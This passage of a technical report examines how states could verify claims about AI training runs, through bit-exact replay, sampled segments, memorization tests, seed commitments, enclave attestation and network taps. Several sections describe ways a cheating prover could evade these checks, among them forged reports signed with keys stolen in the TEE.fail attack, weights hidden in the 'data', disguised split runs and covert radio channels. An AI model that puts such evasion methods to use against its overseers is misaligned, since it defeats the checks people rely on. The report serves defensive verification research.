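The tolerance can be zero if repeating part of the run gives exactly the same bits, a property called bit-exact determinism. The verifier then only has to compare hashes. Srivastava and colleagues achieved bit-exact determinism across different types of chip by having the prover record how it rounded.

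1. Both sides compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The chips disagree only in the last digits, and rounding removes nearly all of these differences.
2. Now and then a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one chip rounds it up while another rounds it down. The prover logs the direction it took for values near such a boundary.
3. The auditor follows the log wherever its own chip would have rounded the other way.

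Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and adapting GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, to Shakespeare's texts. The auditor's final weights were identical to the trainer's for every pairing of the three chip types. A prototype that wrote the log to disk increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. The auditor had to correct an average of only 20 to 25 values per step, a tiny fraction of those logged.

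The method can also locate the source of a dispute. Both sides put hashes of their checkpoints into Merkle trees and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they compare the branches below until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, so a state that accuses another has to show exactly where the record went wrong.

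The size of the log is the main obstacle to using the method on a large run. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, one 16-million-token batch of the Llama run would produce more than 600 gigabytes, almost as much as a copy of the weights. The true figure would be far higher, because the log grows with the size of the model's layers. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many chips to future work, and they assume an auditor that both sides trust with the model and the data.

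*OVIG* (2026), a protocol that checks signals from the gradients, avoids this kind of log. For a million-step run that trains 25 million weights of a 4-billion-weight model, it estimates that exact replay with recorded decisions would cost 4.75 times as much to verify as its own method and require about 1,150 times as much storage and transmission. *OVIG* relies on a paid provider that loses a deposit if a committee catches it cheating, which would be hard to arrange between states.

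Another solution is to fix the order of addition in the software. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn and academic collaborators, includes a library of basic operations that add numbers in the same order on any hardware. This removes the need for a log, but chips can no longer use whichever order is fastest.

Exact repetition is easier if the verifier has the same type of chip in the same arrangement. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that the deterministic settings used for exact repetition slowed training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Most of the slowdown came from computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the text. That computation alone became 23 to 82% slower, with the largest slowdowns on long texts. In *DASH*,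 Qiang, Chen and colleagues report losses of up to 37.9% for the same computation in a newer version of the attention software. They attribute the loss mainly to poor scheduling, which they set out to improve.

Each of the eight chips stored part of the model's weights and fetched the rest when it needed them. The largest runs often also use tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips, so the chips must add up partial results within every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's usual fast method for such sums is not deterministic for data above 128 megabytes. Deterministic settings exist, but they reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose writing a special program for these sums. Until somebody does, 8.2% is too low an estimate of the added cost for a run like Llama 3.1 405B, which used tensor parallelism and 16,384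 chips. Even 8.2% would add $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

The verifier might also be unable to obtain the right hardware. Choi and colleagues mention provers with proprietary chips, and export controls make this a likely problem between the United States and China. Software that imitates a chip's arithmetic might help. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) used this method to reproduce the exact output of several Nvidia chips running finished models. Rounding errors can then serve as evidence, since they depend on the hardware and software that produced them. Nobody has yet shown the same for a large training run. The two sides would also have to agree on where to repeat the computation. In Cankaya's broader design, each side supplies computers it trusts, and they cross-check the results.

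An honest run can fail an exact comparison, because a hardware error in a single number is enough to make the hashes differ. The error carries into all later weights, but only the segment where it occurred fails to match, because each repetition starts from a recorded checkpoint.

### What 300 segments cost and what they catch

Suppose a verifier divides a run of a million steps into 100,000 segments of ten steps each, then picks 300 segments at random and repeats them. It would repeat 3,000 steps, or 0.3% of the run. For the Llama run, this would take about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, a third of what it took to train GPT-3. Meta's full cluster could do this in about five hours, and 1,024 of its chips could do it in a little over three days.

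The table shows the chance that at least one of the 300 segments is false, assuming that repeating a false segment always exposes it. The middle column shows how much training text such segments held in the Llama run.

| False segments | Text in those segments | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 trillion tokens | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 156 billion tokens | 95% |
| 100 | 16 billion tokens | 26% |
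| 10 | 1.6 billion tokens | 3% |
| 1 | 156 million tokens | 0.3% |

The verifier will almost certainly find out if the prover used a different learning rate from the declared one, skipped a tenth of the steps or mixed undeclared data into the whole run. But it will probably miss a forbidden text that appears in only one segment, which can hold more than a thousand books. The verifier would have to repeat half the run to have a 50% chance of finding that text.

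Storage is more of a problem than computation. To repeat a segment, the verifier needs the full state of training at the start of that segment, including the optimizer's state. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two averages for every weight. If each average takes four bytes, a complete checkpoint of the Llama model takes up about 4 terabytes. Storing 100,000 checkpoints would take about 400 petabytes, more than Meta's storage system could hold.

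If its runs are exactly reproducible, the prover can save space by committing to a hash of the state every ten steps but storing the state itself only every hundred steps, which would take about 40 petabytes. When the verifier picks a segment, the prover reruns training from the last stored state to the state it needs, and the hash shows whether the result is correct. For 300 segments this would take about 15,000 extra steps, or 1.5% of the run. This would not work if states only had to match within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues suggest a related method in which the verifier chooses a long stretch, the prover repeats it on its own cluster with more frequent checkpoints, and the verifier narrows the search until what remains is short enough for the verifier to repeat.

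Auditing during the run saves more space. The prover commits to a day's checkpoints, the verifier picks its sample, and the prover deletes the rest. A day of the Llama run had about 15,000 steps, so its 1,500 checkpoints would take about 6 petabytes. *SciCheck* used a similar approach on its small models, committing after each pass through the data, and cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

Tests on realistic equipment are only beginning. In 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, described a pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo says such systems might eventually support claims such as that a run matches its declared code and data.

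### Testing every segment cheaply

Because random sampling is weak against fraud in a few segments, Choi and colleagues looked for a test cheap enough to apply to all of them. They found that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a piece of data d and weights W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out data − error on d.

Held-out data are data that the prover kept out of training. M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then gradually declines. If the prover claims to have trained on certain data between two checkpoints, M for those data should be higher at the second checkpoint than at the first. The verifier only has to run the model on the data, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

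Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They found the same pattern in published checkpoints of three open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for use on frontier models, but it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

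The test can reveal a checkpoint that did not result from training at all, because such a checkpoint shows no recent memorization of the declared data. It can also reveal that the prover skipped some of the data. The verifier finds the increase in M below which only 10% of the held-out data fall, then measures what percentage of the declared data fall below it. Skipped data should behave like held-out data, so if only 4% fall below this threshold, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the declared data. Choi and colleagues simulated provers that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Using only 1% of the data, they could consistently tell even small omissions from honest training.

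Undeclared data are harder to find because verifiers cannot test a model's memory of text they do not know about. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data as computer code to a single segment. The memory test detected neither addition. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, which would lead a verifier to repeat it, and repeating it produced clearly different weights. A modest addition in a few segments could still go undetected.

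The new tests required 1.3% as much computation as the original training run. Repeating suspicious segments takes additional computation, and each of the 18 segments in this experiment was 5.6% of the run. The tests also need access to the real data and weights, so a rival state could use them only in a setting that protects both.

### Commitments made before the run

Repeating a segment shows whether the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness. The prover could still have built a second history, with different data, that leads to the same weights and passes the same check. To ensure that no such history exists, a property they call uniqueness, the verifier has to limit the prover's choices before training begins.

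Shavit proposes that the prover commit to its settings and data batches at the start of the run, when the chip's firmware logs a hash of them. The prover cannot tailor a false history to a snapshot because it does not yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take the snapshot. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the prover publishes a single hash that covers a description of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.

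Choi and colleagues go further and derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ … ∘ H(da) ∘ r).

Here d1 to da are the items of training data, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a short random number that the prover may choose so that it can try several runs on the same data. Public random-number generators turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover later changes a single bit of one item, the seed, the starting weights and the entire order change, and the recorded checkpoints no longer fit the order that the altered data require. A verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the items alone.

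A seed fixes the starting weights completely, while statistical tests can only show that they look random. Using a seed also prevents the prover from evading a limit on run size by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from weights that are claimed to be random but were produced by the previous run.

Developers often change their data during a run, as Meta did. Choi and colleagues therefore let the prover commit to each new set of data before training on it and derive a new seed each time. Each set has to be large enough that the prover cannot try every possible order. A treaty would also have to require an explanation for every commitment, including those for abandoned runs. Otherwise a prover could commit to several versions and later show the most convenient one.

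Shavit suggests that the verifier, too, keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover then has to commit to a transcript without knowing what tests it will face. This might deter a covert adversary even if no single test is conclusive. But a prover is unlikely to let unknown code run on its weights, even on an isolated computer, so the verifier would probably have to reveal each test once the prover had committed. The prover would then be ready for that test the next time.

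### Data that arise during training

Reinforcement learning makes advance commitment much harder because most of the training data are the model's own answers, which a program or another model scores. These answers do not exist when the run begins, so the prover cannot hash them in advance or derive a seed from them. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol for this reason, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in June 2026 and noted that the most capable models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning.

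A partial solution is for the prover to hash each batch of answers just before training on it. The verifier can then repeat a segment and check that these answers changed the weights as recorded. But the prover already knows the current weights when it commits, so it can choose answers based on them, which advance commitment was meant to prevent. The verifier also cannot tell from the hash whether the answers came from the model, since the prover could have written them or taken them from another model.

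It would be better for the prover to commit in advance to everything that determines the answers: the questions, the scoring program and the random seed with which the model chooses its words. If both the answering and the training were reproducible bit for bit, the verifier could repeat them together, though each segment would take more computation. Developers often use different software for the two jobs, and the same weights can give slightly different probabilities in each. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer and therefore everything after it. The prover would have to use reproducible software for both jobs and record details such as how many questions the chips processed at once.

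Some of the data also come from outside the cluster, such as web search results, output from a program that changes over time, or ratings from people. The verifier cannot get the same data again by repeating the step. It can check that the recorded data led to the recorded weights, but it needs other evidence that the data are genuine.

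## Secure enclaves and signed reports from the chip

A verifier would not need to repeat any training if it could trust a record that the hardware made during the run. Many processors can already make such records using a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. For example, a hospital can rent a server, check that it runs the right program, and then send it patient records that the cloud company's staff cannot read.

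Under a treaty, the prover would use an enclave to convince a foreign government that its machine did the declared work. The prover owns the machine as well as the model and the data, so it does not need the enclave to hide the model from the machine's owner. However, the government will be convinced only if the prover could not have interfered with the enclave.

### How a chip shows what it is running

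The process is called attestation, and it has four steps.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a private key into each chip, where the owner cannot read it. The maker also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on. The chip stores these hashes, which engineers call measurements.
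3. While the enclave is running, the processor encrypts whatever the enclave keeps in the server's memory, so the owner's operating system sees only scrambled data.
4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the measurements and that number.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the recipient of a report. The signature must trace back to the maker's certificate, the measurements must match the expected software, and the random number must be the one the recipient just sent. The last check prevents the prover from presenting an old report.

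A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded certain software, but that software may have flaws that the prover can exploit after start-up without changing the measurements. Baker and colleagues point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in a few recent years. They would rely on much smaller programs. A hypervisor, which keeps a server's virtual machines apart, can be as short as tens of thousands of lines, which experts could audit thoroughly and perhaps prove correct.

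Another limit is that a report made at start-up describes the machine before training begins, but the claim is about what happened afterward. The software therefore has to keep recording and signing throughout the run. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a system for models that several parties train together, addresses this limit.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Enclaves first appeared in ordinary processors, which are far too slow to train a large model. Nvidia extended them to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100s used in the Llama run. These chips have their own built-in key, measured start-up and signed reports. A protected job now runs in a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and one or more AI chips join it over an encrypted connection. In confidential mode, the AI chip blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory. The verifier has to check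 reports from both the processor and the AI chip, and so has to trust two makers.

Jobs that need several chips are harder to protect because the chips constantly exchange data. On Hopper servers, Nvidia offers a mode that covers eight chips and the four switches between them, but it leaves the links between the chips unencrypted to save time. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt these links. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, which VentureBeat describes as a first. A run on 16,384 chips would still need 228 of these racks. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a way to join several machines in confidential mode, but said that attesting dozens of components as a single system remains a challenge. The verifier has to know that all the reports come from parts that are working together, and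 that the prover has not borrowed a report from another machine.

The best public measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 chips. They tested only speed, not security, and they work for a company that specializes in confidential computing.

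| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Serving a model from one chip, with adapted software | under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model from eight chips | about 3% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights at a time | 11% |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between chips, while calculation itself was hardly any slower. A 13% slowdown would have lengthened the Llama run from 67 days to about 76. Poorly adapted software loses much more, with performance falling 30 to 40% when serving models. Swapping models in and out of a chip is also slow, because the machine must encrypt and decrypt the weights each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that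 an H100 doing this handled 45 to 70% more work with the protection off. Confidential mode also disables some developer tools for detailed timing and profiling, because they could leak secrets.

None of these tests involved more than one server. On current systems, confidential mode also blocks the direct route between AI chips in different servers, so data must pass through the ordinary processors at both ends, over an encrypted connection that Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 GB per second for each chip. In the Llama run, each chip had to send at least 12 GB per step to chips in other servers, half gradients and half updated weights. Sending 12 GB at 10 GB per second takes 1.2 seconds, a fifth of the average step, and the chips would sit idle for that time unless they could do other work. Meta's network carried up to 50 GB per second per chip, so the same transfer took about a quarter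 of a second.

Researchers at a May 2026 meeting on verification concluded that confidential computing was typically not yet practical for large-scale training, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform may change this, but no one has published independent measurements of a large confidential training run on it.

Some chips have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes letting such chips do the heavy calculation while an enclave in the CPU holds the model and the optimizer's state and repeats a random sample of the chips' work. This is the re-execution described in the previous section, except that the enclave does it during the run, inside the prover's own server.

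### A certificate for the Llama run

An enclave can sign a statement about a whole training run, which Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate. For the running example, the certificate would state that code with hash A, run on data with hash B, produced weights with hash C using N operations. An earlier paper, *GOAT* (2020), describes an enclave that signs a single message tying a hash of the finished weights to a hash of the training data. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software.

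1. Both sides agree on a small supervising program and on the hash it should have. It starts first on each of the 2,048 servers, and the verifier checks a report from every one.
2. The prover loads its training code. The supervising program hashes it, which gives A, and prevents later changes.
3. The prover commits to its training text with a Merkle root, B. The supervising program checks each batch against B before the chips train on it.
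4. After every thousand steps or so, each server hashes its part of the weights, and the servers combine the hashes into one Merkle root. They sign an interim certificate that links the weights at the start of the stretch to the weights at the end and records the work done.
5. When a machine fails, its replacement must pass the same checks before it joins. Training resumes from a checkpoint that matches the last certificate. Meta would have gone through this several times a day.
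6. At the end, the servers sign a certificate with A, B, C and the total, N.

If the prover changes its code or data during the run, as Meta did, the certificate must list several values of A and B. Checkpoint averaging and later rounds of training also need certificates, each starting from the weights in the previous one, so that the final C identifies the model people use rather than a half-finished one.

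The software could calculate N from the model's size and the number of tokens it has processed, but then the verifier must trust that the software identified the model correctly. Counting chip-hours, as Baker and colleagues suggest, is simpler but gives only an upper limit. The Llama run took about 26 million chip-hours, in which H100s working at full speed could have carried out 9.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the true number.

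The verifier receives three hashes and a count. It learns nothing about the architecture, the text or the weights, provided that the prover withholds the number of tokens. If the verifier knew that number, it could divide N by six times the number of tokens and get the size of the model. The hashes become useful later. When the prover submits a model for safety tests or serves it to customers, an enclave can hash the weights it has loaded and compare the result with C. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart mentions this as a way to catch a prover that submits a weaker model for testing. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors worked.)

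An enclave's certificate can be accurate and still mislead the verifier. Baker and colleagues describe a prover whose "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "data". The enclave would correctly certify that code A, run on data B, produced weights C, even though the weights came from a different, undeclared run. The verifier therefore needs to know what the code does and what the data contain, which it cannot learn from a hash.

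An agreed test program could inspect the training code and data inside an enclave and output only the result. It might check that the code calculates gradients in the usual way, or search the text for prohibited biological sequences. The prover can read the test program in advance to make sure that it outputs very little. A "pass" or "fail" result is one bit, while the Llama weights are about 6.5 trillion bits. The verifier can keep its test questions encrypted so that the prover cannot prepare for them. The enclave therefore lets both parties use secret inputs in the same computation, which is hard to arrange in any other way on the prover's own premises.

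*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind of testing. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the audit and signs a report linking hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to one overall result. The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, which was about 100 times slower than using an AI chip and cost far more per token. Confidential AI chips should remove most of the slowdown and extra cost. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

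The prover could still switch confidential mode off and train something else, so the verifier also needs a way to detect missing certificates or unexplained chip-hours.

### The maker's keys

A signed report can be trusted only if the chip maker's certificate can be trusted. Whoever controls the maker's keys could certify a key stored in an ordinary file as if it were built into a chip, then use it to sign any report. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so a Chinese inspector checking an American cluster would have to believe that the US government had never asked any of them to help forge reports.

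In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer whose company uses enclaves thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they sell, and that a secret government order could force them to hand over the keys of particular machines. The engineer calls this speculative. The danger is greater under a treaty, because the government that could issue the order may be the prover or may be protecting a company that is.

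If the prover is Chinese and the chips are Nvidia's, an American verifier has less reason to worry that the chipmaker is helping the prover, but the prover must worry that the chips contain hidden access for American intelligence. China increasingly uses its own chips, partly because of American export controls. Huawei has developed its own form of confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues. Washington would have to trust Huawei to accept a report from a Huawei chip, just as Beijing has to trust Nvidia to accept one from an Nvidia chip.

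The two sides could record the public key of every chip when the prover installs it and reject reports signed with any other key. This would prevent a chipmaker from later making up keys for chips that don't exist, though the chipmaker could still have kept copies of the private keys in real chips. A chip that generates its own private key would solve that problem, if both sides could confirm that its circuits work that way.

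Using enclaves from several makers can help. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an auditor can run the same test on all of them and let each party choose which report to believe. A false result would then require several makers to cheat in the same way. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the model, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak it. For a training run, the prover would also have to train the model twice, on chips that round their sums differently.

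Even an honest chipmaker may produce an insecure chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security hardware. Security experts they interviewed recommended a separate module used only for security, but Nvidia's chips assign security tasks to a processor that also handles other tasks. The experts also said that chipmakers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Faster chips sell better than more secure ones. A flaw in the silicon usually remains for the life of the chip.

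### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves in server processors. All three require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | older Intel servers | secrecy of the enclave and of the key that signs its reports |
| Battering RAM | older Intel and AMD servers | secrecy, and protection against changes to the enclave's memory |
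| TEE.fail | current Intel and AMD servers | secrecy, including Intel's signing keys on fully updated machines |

For verification, the theft of signing keys matters most. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign reports for software running outside any enclave, and the reports passed every check. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, which made an unprotected job on an AI chip appear protected. The link between the Nvidia chip's report and the processor's was weak enough that they could do this without breaking into the Nvidia chip. A prover with the same ability could sign a certificate for a training run that never took place.

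The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had often argued that only well-equipped laboratories could attack the enclaves.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for these attacks. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public register of security flaws, and it advised customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are guarded. It did recommend a feature of its newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement it made four weeks after WireTap became public. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope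 and plans no update, according to a forum post. In a 2026 summary of their work, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with a software update, and they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A large cloud company has a reputation to lose, and its guards and cameras keep strangers away from its servers. The commercial design therefore assumes that anyone with physical access is trustworthy. A treaty cannot rely on that assumption, because the prover has physical access and is also the main suspect. The prover employs the guards, can open its own servers in private, and can spend far more than $1,000.

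Without opening the machine, its owner can sometimes use software to infer what an enclave is doing from its effects on shared hardware. Intel also excludes many such leaks from its guarantees. These leaks mainly threaten the verifier's secret tests, since the prover already has its own weights.

After the attacks, some users of enclaves began to accept reports only from processors in known, guarded places. Intel has also published a scheme in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls that particular machine. The forum post calls this the most important near-term development, though the tools were not yet available when the post appeared. Under a treaty, joint inspectors could sign the statement after examining the machine. They would then have to keep watching it, because a key stolen later would still be on the list of approved keys.

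### Hardware that both sides can examine

Chip makers can respond to distrust by publishing the design of the part that holds the keys, as Shavit recommended. OpenTitan, a project that Google began with the British nonprofit lowRISC, provides an open design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is an open design for a block that makers can build into larger processors. The block measures the software at start-up and signs the reports. Experts from both sides could study either design for hidden functions before any chips are made.

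Baker and colleagues warn that an open block might be a decoy, so the verifier has to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it and has no second, secret way to start. An open block also protects only what stays inside it. The 2025 theft of the key for signing reports would have failed if that key had never entered the server's ordinary memory. But Chuang and colleagues also took an application's secret key directly from an enclave, so protecting the signing key would not have been enough.

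The verifier must also check that the factory built what the designers published, for instance by taking sample chips apart and scanning them. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security module, or taking apart many copies of the chip at once and scanning a different layer of each. Another option is to rerun the software that turned the design into a layout and see whether the result matches. However, the software may not produce the same layout twice, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Either method requires the maker to disclose valuable designs. Baker and colleagues think this may do less harm than it seems to, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips.

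If neither side trusts the maker's list of approved measurements, they need another source for the expected hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides jointly simulate the start-up of a compliant machine in a protected setting and record the hashes it produces.

To guard against attacks that rely on physical access, the parties could put servers in enclosures that show visible damage if someone opens them, film them continuously and inspect a random sample. Speakers at the AViD workshop described sensors that detect tampering from changes in the hardware's physical properties. These measures make an attack harder and, more importantly for a covert adversary, more likely to be detected. They also bring foreign cameras and inspectors into the data center, which confidential computing had seemed to make unnecessary.

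The figures Ansari cited for new on-chip mechanisms add up to between five and a half and eight years from the start of development to widespread use. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort, using purpose-built verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. For now, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell chips is good enough for claims about low-sensitivity work at a limited scale, but not for the most sensitive computations.

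A company that wants to reassure a regulator or a customer could therefore start using signed reports now. The AViD summary concludes that reports from hardware inside the adversary's own data center are probably not sufficient between hostile states, and that evidence the verifier collects from outside the chip is likely harder to manipulate.

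## Network taps that record what the chips exchange

A verifier can collect evidence without relying on a cluster's chips by placing network taps on the cables that connect the chips to each other and to the outside world. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are already common in finance. The German stock exchange uses 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

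In June 2026 MIRI published Cankaya's system overview, which builds a whole verification scheme around taps. The taps hash all traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips, and the prover must later explain the hashes that the verifier picks, as it does with weight snapshots. The scheme needs no new AI chips, and Cankaya wants it ready for use within weeks or months of an agreement. The overview is still a draft, and some of the objections below come from its first readers.

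The overview assumes the worst about both sides, each of which may be a government working with all its domestic companies. It treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, as the hardest violation to catch. A count of operations would not reveal this, so the evidence has to identify every computation the model performs. Cankaya reasons that a system able to do that would also detect undeclared training.

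### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a prover has declared that a cluster only serves finished models, and a customer sends the cluster a question. The recording works as follows.

1. The question reaches a group of a few hundred chips over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as engineers' commands, file transfers and other customers' questions.
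2. Networks split data into small packets. The tap hashes the contents of these packets in groups, without regard to where a question or file begins. One hash may cover the end of one answer and the start of another.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal. Each side notes when the hashes arrive. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
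4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent the correct hashes and no other data.
5. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.

The checking may happen much later.

1. The verifier sends the hashes it has chosen into a trusted cluster at the prover's site, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
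2. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation. These include the weights, the type of chip, the software versions and the number of questions the chips processed at once.
3. Each side has its own computers in the trusted cluster. They separately check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and the answer, and run the model to see whether it gives that answer.
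4. They test whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the cluster. It may consist only of the challenged hashes if all is well, or of the hashes of suspicious data if not.

A prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails the challenge. If the model gives a different answer from the recorded one, the two sides have to investigate, because the prover may have lied or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if their computers disagree, and no result leaves the cluster. A dishonest verifier could program its computer to disagree on purpose, and each withheld result would reveal one bit about the secret data. The parties therefore have to agree in advance how many such failures they will tolerate.

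### Why the taps do so little

A tap sits in the prover's building and has access to the prover's most valuable secrets, yet the verifier has to rely on its output. Cankaya therefore limits the tap to finding where each packet's contents begin and hashing them. The tap's circuits are fixed, and it runs no software that an attacker could corrupt. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a suitable chip because the buyer configures its circuits after manufacture, so someone who wants to sabotage it at the factory can't know what circuits it will hold.

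Cankaya runs the programs that judge the evidence on separate computers, because they are complicated and change whenever the rules do. The parties can then write a new test without replacing any taps. They can also run new tests on old records, so a cheating prover has to fool tests that have not been written yet. The programs will have flaws, but they run on isolated machines and process only a small sample of the records.

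Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The overview's design relies on duplication instead. Ideally, devices from several makers would compute the same hashes, and a mismatch would show that one of them is faulty or compromised. The trusted cluster would contain at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way to avoid a mismatch. Cankaya has not yet worked out how a device that finds a mismatch could raise an alarm that the other side can't suppress.

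The only parts that both sides must trust contain no logic. An optical splitter, for example, can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

A tap is useless if the prover can lay another cable around it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would also monitor radio and sound signals, since a computer can leak data through both. These channels are slow. The fastest demonstrated example in the paper is a radio signal from a computer's memory that carries about 1,000 bits per second over three meters. At that speed, smuggling out the Llama weights would take about 200 years. A short message could still get through, so the aim is to keep hidden channels too slow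 to matter, not to eliminate them.

The overview's cost target for the whole system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya expects governments and companies to resist anything much more expensive. The study of network taps sets a stricter limit of 5% for the taps, with the same ideal of 1%.

### At the edge of the data center and inside it

Materials for the taps should cost less than that, according to Cankaya's study, but its estimates exclude guards and other physical security, which could cost far more than the taps.

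| Tapped cables | What the cables carry | Materials, as a share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data center and the outside world | questions, answers, commands, files | about 0.01% or less |
| Between the chips and the storage disks | training data, weights being loaded, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical cables between servers and racks | gradients, weights, intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |
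| Copper cables inside servers and racks | data shared by neighboring chips | no estimate |

Taps at the edge are cheap because text uses little bandwidth. Cankaya calculates that 256 H100s answering questions at full speed send out less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even if a data center with 200,000 chips had a hundred times the traffic this implies, the parts for its taps would cost about $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

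Edge taps would also have easily handled the Llama run. The training text would have been about 60 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token, and the finished weights 0.8 terabytes. The verifier would have held hashes of all the inputs and the finished model, but no evidence of what happened in between.

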